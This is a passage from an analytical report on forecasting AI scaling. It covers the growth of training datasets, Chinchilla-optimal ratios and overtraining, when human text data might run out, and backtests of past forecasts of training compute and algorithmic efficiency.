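The catch-up rate is suited to estimating how soon smaller developers can match an existing model. If a capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of 16x a year would cut that to 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, in about ten months. At Ho and colleagues' 2.7x a year, it would take about 28 months. Using the catch-up rate to forecast the frontier would be a mistake, because the rate comes largely from models that learned from bigger ones. Combined with 5x annual growth in training compute, it would imply that effective compute grows at least 80-fold a year.

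## Training data: growth before and after the change in model sizing

The break in the training data trend has the best-understood cause of the three inputs. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers were making language models too large and training them on too little text. Most developers have since changed their practice, so growth rates from before 2022 reflect an approach they no longer use.

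### How dataset size is counted

The unit of data is a word or token for text, an image for vision and a step of play for games. A tiny image therefore counts as much as a very detailed one, and totals for text and images can't be added together. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) counts each image as about 30 text tokens, a midpoint between estimates of three tokens and several hundred.

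Dataset size excludes repeated passes, so a model trained twice on the same trillion tokens has a dataset of one trillion, but its training compute depends on the two trillion it processed. The difference has usually been small so far, because most large language models are trained on their data about once.

Words and tokens are easy to mix up. In the table behind Epoch AI's latest growth figure, Llama 2-7B has 1.5 trillion data points and Llama 2-70B has 2 trillion, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller figure is in words, at 0.75 words per token. If a data series switches from words to tokens halfway through, the fitted slope rises by about 0.01 OOM a year over a 15-year window and about 0.06 over a three-year one.

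### Growth rates from different windows

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected dataset sizes for more than 200 models. Language datasets had grown by 0.22 OOM a year since 1990, and image datasets by 0.09. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used MNIST or ImageNet, so the image trend partly reflects how rarely researchers changed their benchmarks. Language data seemed to grow faster after 2014, but Villalobos and Ho had too few models to be confident.

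Later estimates for language start in 2010, and the table compares them.

| Estimate | Window | Growth a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Ho, 79 language models | 1990 to 2022 | 0.22 OOM (1.7x) | 13-fold |
| Villalobos and colleagues, about 80 large language models | 2010 to 2024 | 0.38 OOM (2.4x) | 79-fold |
| Our World in Data, large language models | 2010 to October 2024 | 0.48 OOM (3x) | 240-fold |
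| Epoch AI, language models | September 2010 to August 2025 | 0.57 OOM (3.7x) | 690-fold |

The window for the last row comes from the dates in Epoch AI's table, since the page doesn't state one.

Dropping the years before 2010 probably explains much of the first increase, and the larger datasets of recent years explain some of the rest. The mix of models also affects the slope. Epoch AI's table includes dozens of research models trained on the same few small collections, of about 1 million, 2 million or 100 million words, and nearly all of these models date from before mid-2022. As such models become rarer in the table's later years, the fitted line gets steeper even if nobody builds a larger dataset.

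The largest datasets have grown more slowly than the headline rate of 3.7x a year. Google's translation system GNMT had 3.9×10¹¹ data points in September 2016, and no language model in the table passed it until October 2020. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 3.6×10¹³ in April 2025, a growth rate of 1.7x a year since GNMT. The table's only larger entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 1.5×10¹⁴. That is more than six times the figure for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day, and the table includes no explanation for the difference. Forecasters should check what the 3.7x rate measures before using it to project the size of the largest dataset.

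### The Chinchilla result

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little data or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3's compute and size imply that it processed about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's Chinchilla followed the new rule. It used slightly less compute than the company's earlier model Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on nearly five times as much data.

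The tokens needed at any level of compute follow from the formula C = 6·N·D. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and so

D = √(r·C/6)

With r = 20 and a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, D is about 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 91 billion parameters. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it is about 18 trillion tokens, for 910 billion parameters. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore needs only ten times as much data. In growth rates,

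g_D = (g_C + g_r)/2

where each g is in OOM a year. If r stays fixed, data grows half as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, so compute growth of 5x a year means data growth of 2.2x.

Developers before 2022 did not follow this path. Training compute rose 2.8-fold between GPT-3 (May 2020) and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021), but the number of tokens processed stayed just under 300 billion because the extra compute went into a model three times as large. A forecaster who looked only at these models would have concluded that data needs had stopped growing.

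The new rule also raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters from 1.7 to 20, which multiplies the data needed at a given compute budget by about 3.4. That is equal to a year and a half of growth at 2.2x a year. At Villalobos and Ho's rate of 1.7x a year, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have grown to about 6.7 trillion by April 2025, less than a fifth of what Qwen3 used.

A window that starts in March 2022, when DeepMind published the result, still includes some models sized the old way. Epoch AI lists BLOOM, from July 2022, at about two tokens per parameter and GLM-130B, from August, at about three. Their developers had presumably chosen a size before they could use the new rule. A fit to this window would count the switch from these models to later ones as ordinary growth.

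### Two ways to project the need for data

*Will we run out of data?* estimates when language models will need all the public text that people have written. One of its two projections of demand starts from the size of today's largest datasets and extends their past growth rate. In the 2024 revision, that means starting at about 10 trillion tokens and growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.27 to 0.48), which leads to more than a quadrillion tokens by 2030.

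The other method projects training compute and converts it into tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. It doesn't use past dataset sizes, so it avoids the 2022 break in their growth, but it depends on every choice of years made in the compute forecast.

The next table gives the first version's median dates for running out, with 90% intervals.

| Stock | Dataset growth carried forward | Data needs derived from compute |
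|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

Over two years, extrapolating the past trend and forecasting from compute gave almost the same result. For low-quality text, the compute forecast gave a date eight years later than the past trend did, probably because the paper used Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection, in which growth slows towards Moore's law. For images, the past trend gave the later date because image datasets had grown so slowly.

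The 2024 revision combined the two methods for public text and gave a median year of 2028. The methods now roughly agree, because compute growth of 5x a year implies data growth of 0.35 OOM a year under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, close to the measured 0.38.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a shorter account of the revision, attributes the later date to a larger estimate of the stock. In 2022, Epoch counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Researchers also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of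 two to five.

The new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds several hundred trillion tokens. The full calculation gives 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of these tokens without hurting performance much. After allowing for reuse, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

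A short formula separates the effects of stock and growth. If the stock S is fixed, the time until datasets reach it is

T = log₁₀(S/D₀)/g

With D₀ at 10 trillion tokens in 2024, training datasets already match the old stock of 10 trillion. Raising the stock to 300 trillion, while keeping the growth rate of 0.22 OOM a year that Villalobos and Ho measured, delays that point by 6.7 years. Raising growth to 0.38 OOM a year as well shortens the delay by 2.8 years, to 3.9. This split between the two effects is approximate because the first version of the paper also used a compute forecast.

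The paper's first version was roughly right about demand for training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, more than the paper's estimate of the total stock of high-quality text.

The growth rate and the stock contribute about equally to the remaining uncertainty in the date. The interval for growth puts it 3.1 to 5.5 years after 2024, and the interval for the stock puts it 2.6 to 5.3 years after. Growth of 3.7x a year, Epoch AI's later rate, would put it 2.6 years after 2024, and growth of 1.7x a year, the rate for the largest datasets, would put it 6.4 years after.

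New sources of text would only slightly delay the date when the stock runs out, because demand grows exponentially. Doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook would delay it by about a year and a half, and they doubt that developers could use most of that text. The web's own growth, which they estimate at 0% to 10% a year, matters even less.

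The stock of 300 trillion tokens includes reuse, while dataset sizes count each token once. Developers would therefore run short of fresh text one to two years before that date and then have to reuse more text.

### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more data needs more training compute to reach the same quality, but less compute to run. Developers who expect many users therefore train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, a practice researchers call overtraining.

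The table uses Epoch AI's figures to compare some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with Chinchilla. Active parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token.

| Model | Date | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
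| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1x a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Kimi K2 has a lower ratio than Chinchilla, however, if all its parameters are counted. Active parameters are the right ones for the compute formula, but Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter was worked out for dense models, which use every parameter for each token. Some apparent overtraining may therefore be a sensible ratio for sparse models. Llama 3.1-405B also stayed fairly close to the rule, so the trend is weaker among large dense models.

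A rising ratio could explain most of the recent growth in data. If compute grows 5x a year and the ratio grows 3.1x, the formula gives data growth of 3.9x a year, close to Epoch AI's 3.7x. The match may be partly luck, since the compute rate comes from frontier models and the ratio from open-weight ones. Once developers stop raising the ratio, data growth falls to 2.2x a year, or 56-fold over five years instead of about 950-fold.

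The ratio may level off. Epoch AI modelled developers' revenues and costs and found that overtraining up to 100-fold might be worthwhile, depending on demand. Models that start at 20 times Chinchilla's ratio would reach that limit in about 17 months at 3.1x a year. If the ratio does level off, extrapolating the 3.7x rate for much longer would repeat the mistake of treating a one-off adjustment as lasting growth.

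Overtraining also brings forward the date when training data runs out. Training at five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 2.2 (√5) times as much data for the same compute, which is about one year's growth in dataset size. This moves Epoch AI's projected date from 2028 to 2027. At 100 times the optimal ratio, data needs rise tenfold and the date moves to 2025.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

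Text written by AI models could let datasets keep growing after developers have used all the human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate, it would generate about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's whole dataset. Villalobos and colleagues thought in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

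If synthetic text becomes common, total tokens will no longer measure the amount of human text in datasets. The total could keep rising at the same rate while the amount of human text levels off. An analyst comparing datasets with the stock of human text would need to count human and synthetic text separately.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have been using compute to improve models after their initial training. The attempts a model makes at this stage use compute but no new web text. If half of a training run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, the 20-token rule applies only to the other half, and the text needed falls by 29%. If the share is 90%, the text needed falls by 68%, which delays exhaustion by about 1.4 years. The compute method needs a forecast of this share,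 but the years before reasoning models provide almost no evidence for one.

When text runs out, developers can also keep scaling by training larger models on the same data. Epoch AI estimates that this could give gains equivalent to at most about two orders of magnitude of compute. At the current growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that would last about three years.

### Missing data on recent models

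Dataset-size records are weakest for the models that matter most when forecasting the frontier. The table behind the 3.7x figure includes no Claude or Gemini model, and no OpenAI flagship after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. Recent growth estimates are therefore based largely on models from Meta, Chinese companies and others that publish their dataset sizes.

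The 3.7x figure, which uses data to August 2025, appears to be Epoch AI's latest for dataset growth. Its dashboard *Machine Learning Trends* had a section on training data in June 2024. The 5 November 2026 edition gives growth rates for training compute, chips and capabilities, but not for datasets.

Compute estimates can partly fill the gap. If all of Grok 4's estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP had gone into initial training, the model would have processed about 41 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and about 180 trillion at 20 times that ratio. The higher figure is more than half of the estimated stock of usable human text, counting repeated use. Any compute that xAI spent on reinforcement learning would lower both figures.

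## How forecasts made from different periods turned out

Forecasters can test a rule for choosing past years by using it to forecast dates that have already passed. Most published tests concern the size of the largest training run, because at least rough estimates of its actual size exist.

### How a fair backtest works

To backtest a forecasting rule, an analyst first writes down the whole rule: which models count, where the window starts, which outliers to drop, what curve to fit and which value to project from. The analyst then picks a past date, applies the rule using only what people knew at that date, and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this from many dates shows whether one good result was luck.

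Errors should be scored on a logarithmic scale:

e = log₁₀(forecast / outcome)

A score of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low. Ranking forecasts by the difference between forecast and outcome would be misleading. If the outcome is 2×10²⁵ FLOP, a forecast of 3×10²⁶ misses by 2.8×10²⁶ and a forecast of 8×10²³ misses by only 1.9×10²⁵, even though the first is 15 times too high and the second is 25 times too low.

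Farmer and Lafond also divided each forecast error by the technology's usual yearly variation before pooling the errors, so that the most volatile technologies didn't dominate the average. Anyone who pools tests on notable and frontier models needs a similar adjustment, because notable models scatter much more widely around their trend than frontier models do.

Using only what people knew at the time is the hardest condition to meet. Cutting today's database off at an earlier date isn't enough, because Epoch AI's staff have since added models from before that date and revised old estimates.

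### The end of the 2018 trend

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Almost three years later, Lyzhov checked this trend against the largest training runs since then. Compute had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To be on the trend in early 2021, a model would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

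Most of this gap opened after GPT-3 came out. By Lohn and Musser's figures, GPT-3 was about 5.6 times below the trend. The trend line then rose eight- or ninefold by early 2021, while Lyzhov found no larger training run. Together, these account for a gap of 40 to 50 times, and the rest probably comes from small differences in where each analyst drew the trend line.

Lyzhov's conclusion also depended on a disputed estimate. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar at 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov got 2×10²³ from DeepMind's later description of the training, and a reader then lowered this to 6×10²² after noticing a confusion between chips and circuit boards. The highest of the three figures is 40 times the lowest.

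Lyzhov was right that the 2018 trend had ended, but the slow growth that followed was an even worse guide to the next three years. The compute used in the largest training run grew 1.5-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. At that rate, the largest run in March 2023 would have used about 5×10²³ FLOP, roughly one-fortieth of what GPT-4 used. A forecaster who started at the latest apparent break would have made this prediction, though Lyzhov did not.

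### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI tested whether growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of the largest later models. GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and used 3×10²³ FLOP. The two rates gave 1×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2×10²⁵ for that model. For December 2023, they gave 4×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵, compared with an estimated 5×10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

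This was more a consistency check than a backtest, because Epoch AI had fitted those rates to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI therefore also calculated rates using only models released before June 2020. These were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so a forecaster at the time would have had to choose from a range of roughly 3x to 7x.

Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 4.4x a year, which is outside the 90% intervals of both earlier estimates (2.7x to 3.8x and 5.9x to 8.0x). The choice of sample mattered more than the statistical error within either sample.

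The next table applies these two rates and four published doubling times to the same 34 months, always starting from GPT-3.

| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Overlap with the test period | Forecast for March 2023 | Compared with 2×10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | none | 3×10²⁶ | 15 times too high |
| Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 4.3 months | none | 7×10²⁵ | 3.6 times too high |
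| Notable models, 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 21 months | 2×10²⁵ | close |
| Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7.2 months | none | 8×10²⁴ | 2.5 times too low |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to February 2022 | 9.9 months | 21 months | 3×10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Lyzhov's largest runs, 2018 to 2020 | over 24 months | none | 8×10²³ at most | at least 25 times too low |

The comparison unfairly favors the most accurate rate, because Epoch AI fitted it to data covering 21 of the 34 months. A forecaster who read that study in February 2022 could only have used the rate from then on. One of the largest models they could have started from was Megatron-Turing NLG, from October 2021, which used about 2.8 times GPT-3's compute. From that model, a doubling time of 5.7 months gives 7×10²⁴ FLOP by March 2023, a third of the actual figure. A doubling time of 9.9 months gives a seventh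 of the actual figure.

In May 2020, neither of those rates had been estimated yet. The best-known estimates were OpenAI's doubling times of 3.4 months for recent systems and two years for the period before 2012. The 3.4-month doubling time would have led to a forecast 15 times too high, and the two-year doubling time to a forecast 25 times too low.

The middle rows of the table are too close together to rank. Suppose the largest run follows the random walk with drift described earlier, with yearly noise of 0.3 OOM and a growth rate estimated from ten yearly changes. A forecast 34 months ahead then has a standard error of 0.57 OOM, or a factor of 3.7. Doubling times from 4.3 to 7.2 months all give forecasts within one standard error of the outcome. The 3.4-month and 24-month doubling times miss by more than two standard errors, so the test counts against them but gives little evidence about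 the others.

### How the starting model changes the ranking

GPT-3 is a convenient starting point because it came at the end of a lull, just before growth picked up. Starting from AlphaGo Zero gives a different result. Analysts at the time estimated its training compute at about 2×10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating from October 2017 to March 2023 with a doubling time of 5.7 months gives 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 27 times GPT-4's compute. A doubling time of 9.9 months gives 2×10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly GPT-4's compute.

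The next table tests four rates over three consecutive periods. It keeps each rate fixed instead of refitting it at each starting date, so it isn't a full backtest.

| Doubling time | AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, 31 months | GPT-3 to GPT-4, 34 months | GPT-4 to Grok 4, 28 months | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 370 times too high | 15 times too high | 12 times too high | 56-fold |
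| 5.7 months | 29 times too high | close | 1.2 times too high | 7-fold |
| 9.9 months | 6 times too high | 6 times too low | 3.5 times too low | 5-fold |
| 24 months | 1.6 times too high | 25 times too low | 11 times too low | 10-fold |

The 9.9-month rate has the lower root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, even though it was not close in any period. The 5.7-month rate has a much lower median of the three errors, at 1.2-fold compared with sixfold. An analyst who chose the error measure after seeing this table could justify either rate.

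The ranking also depends on the version of the data. With Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, which is much lower, Google's GNMT, from September 2016, would be a more sensible starting point for the first period. The 5.7-month rate would then be only 4.6 times too high in that period, and its root-mean-square error would fall to 2.4-fold. The 9.9-month rate's error would be 3.9-fold, so the ranking would reverse, with the 5.7-month rate ahead.

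### The 2022 projection for 2025

Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which blended fast recent growth with Moore's law, was too low for the largest training run of 2025. Its median was about 8×10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁵·⁹⁰), and the top of its range was about 1.4×10²⁶ (10²⁶·¹⁴). The largest known run that year was Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 6.3 times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range.

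The assumed return to slower growth explains little of the forecast's error. In the most pessimistic of the three scenarios, fast growth lasts about eight years, so the formula still gives the fast rate a weight of 0.93 in 2025. With doubling times of 6 months for fast growth and 20 months for slow growth, this lowers growth in 2025 from 4x to about 3.6x a year. Removing the slowdown would raise the projection for 2025 by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, depending on whether the simulation accumulates growth year by year or applies the 2025 rate to the whole period.

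The exact date matters more, because the projection gives a value for "2025" without naming a month. At the start of January, the largest known run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which is inside the range and slightly below the median. Grok 3 exceeded the range in February. If the projection refers to January, its median for July, when xAI released Grok 4, would be about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 would then be 3.2 times the median and still above the range.

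The same forecast was therefore slightly too high in January and several times too low by the end of February. The size of the largest run stays level until someone breaks the record, then jumps. A forecaster should specify in advance the date on which the forecast will be checked, or forecast the average of the five or ten largest models, which changes more smoothly.

The narrow range was a bigger problem than the median. According to the published description, the simulated paths all started from the same level and followed smooth curves, with no allowance for a developer training a model far above or below the trend. Random yearly noise of 0.3 OOM would by itself give a 95% range of about tenfold in each direction after three years, which would have included Grok 4.

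Some of the miss may also come from error in the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a total of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would mean that the chips ran at 56% of their peak. At 35%, the top of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training in its cost estimates, the total would be about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which is still about twice the top of the projected range. Training at 8-bit precision could support the estimate of 5×10²⁶, however.

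### Forecasts from the 2024 report

The growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 report can be tested more fairly, because the report came out more than a year before Grok 4. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 at the recommended 4x to 5x a year gives 4.5×10²⁶ to 6.4×10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. The estimate for Grok 4 is within that range.

However, the rates the report did not recommend would also have done well. Growth of 3.3x a year, the estimate that includes the AlphaGo pair, gives 3.3×10²⁶, and 5.3x a year, the rate since 2010, gives 7.0×10²⁶. Both are within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome. The two rates differ by a factor of only 1.6 a year, so their forecasts take 2.3 years to differ threefold, and nineteen months was too short to decide between them.

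Forecasts for the period since July 2025 are harder to score. If training compute had grown 3.3x to 5.3x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP between December 2025 and February 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run in its summary of findings. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

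Extrapolating from a single company's models did worse. According to Transformer, earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5's pre-training at 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The earlier GPT models were few and all came from a period when OpenAI improved its models mainly by making them bigger, so a forecaster could not have told from them that OpenAI might stop doing so.

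### A forecast of algorithmic efficiency

There is less to report on algorithmic efficiency, but one well-known forecast missed badly because it assumed efficiency would improve too slowly. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI model with human-level abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came fairly close on how fast spending would grow and computing prices would fall. But she assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3x a year, and Epoch AI's later estimate was 3x. Over five years, that difference alone makes the forecast of effective compute 65 times too low.

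Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's rate of about 1.7x a year for image classifiers. She lowered it to about 1.3x because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to improve. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest.

A different start year would not have solved this problem. Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's accuracy, had become easy to reach, while the later estimates concern language models over many of the same years. Most of the evidence for 3x a year comes from before 2020, so it is weak evidence of what happened afterward. If Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1x is closer to the truth, Cotra's rate was too low by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 2.3.

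Astral Codex Ten also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticising Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other main inputs. Using a wide range for it would have included that uncertainty in the final dates.

### Few episodes and uncertain outcomes

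Only five periods of 34 months fit between 2010 and 2026 without overlapping. Starting a new forecast every month would produce far more scores, but neighbouring forecasts would share nearly all their data and most of the period they predict. The tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which both start from GPT-3, also overlap by 34 months.

With so few episodes, some rules will look good by chance. Suppose a useless rule has a 50% chance of landing within a factor of three of the outcome. It has a one-in-eight chance of doing so three times in a row. If an analyst tries eight such rules and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 66%. Real rules share much of their data, which lowers that figure, but analysts have tried far more than eight combinations of dates, samples and curves.

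The outcomes are also estimates. In a 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI graded its GPT-4 figure as low-precision and estimated the compute of some other models from their test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI later raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from the list's 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP to 2.1×10²⁶, a change as large as the gap between most of the competing forecasts.

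### Guarding against hindsight

Excluding large-scale models would have improved the forecast of GPT-4's training compute. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with Epoch AI's 3.7-month doubling time for all models up to AlphaZero gives about nine times GPT-4's actual compute, while the 4.5-month doubling time without large-scale models gives less than three times. But Epoch AI separated large-scale models from ordinary ones in 2022, after seeing four more years of data. An analyst in early 2018 could as easily have decided to follow the largest models.

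The main safeguard is to write the exclusion rule before fitting the trend and apply it to every model it covers. A rule excluding systems that generated most of their training data by playing games, for example, would remove AlphaStar as well as the two AlphaGo models. The analyst should also save a copy of the database and specify which estimate will decide the outcome, on what date, and what happens if Epoch AI revises it.

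Analysts can also publish the result for every reasonable window and sample instead of only the preferred one, and they should vary the choices that affect the result. Group size made little difference in Epoch AI's tests, where frontier growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. But switching from frontier to notable models before June 2020 changed the rate from 6.9x to 3.2x. A reader who saw only the first comparison would have thought the forecast was much more certain than it was.

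The published range should then cover the spread between windows, the statistical error within each window and the chance that future models depart from the trend. For GPT-4, the two rates from before June 2020 give 8×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP, and the outcome fell between them. Either of the narrower bootstrap intervals would have excluded it, although a ninefold range may look unhelpful.

Forecasts published before the outcome avoid hindsight, but they help compare methods only if the methods give different answers. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. Compute would need to grow only about 1.4x a year from Grok 4's estimated level to reach that threshold, so nearly every method in this debate gives the answer "yes". Asking for the compute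 of the largest run on a fixed date would separate the methods. For June 2027, growth of 3.3x a year gives about 5×10²⁷ FLOP, and 5.3x gives about 1.2×10²⁸.
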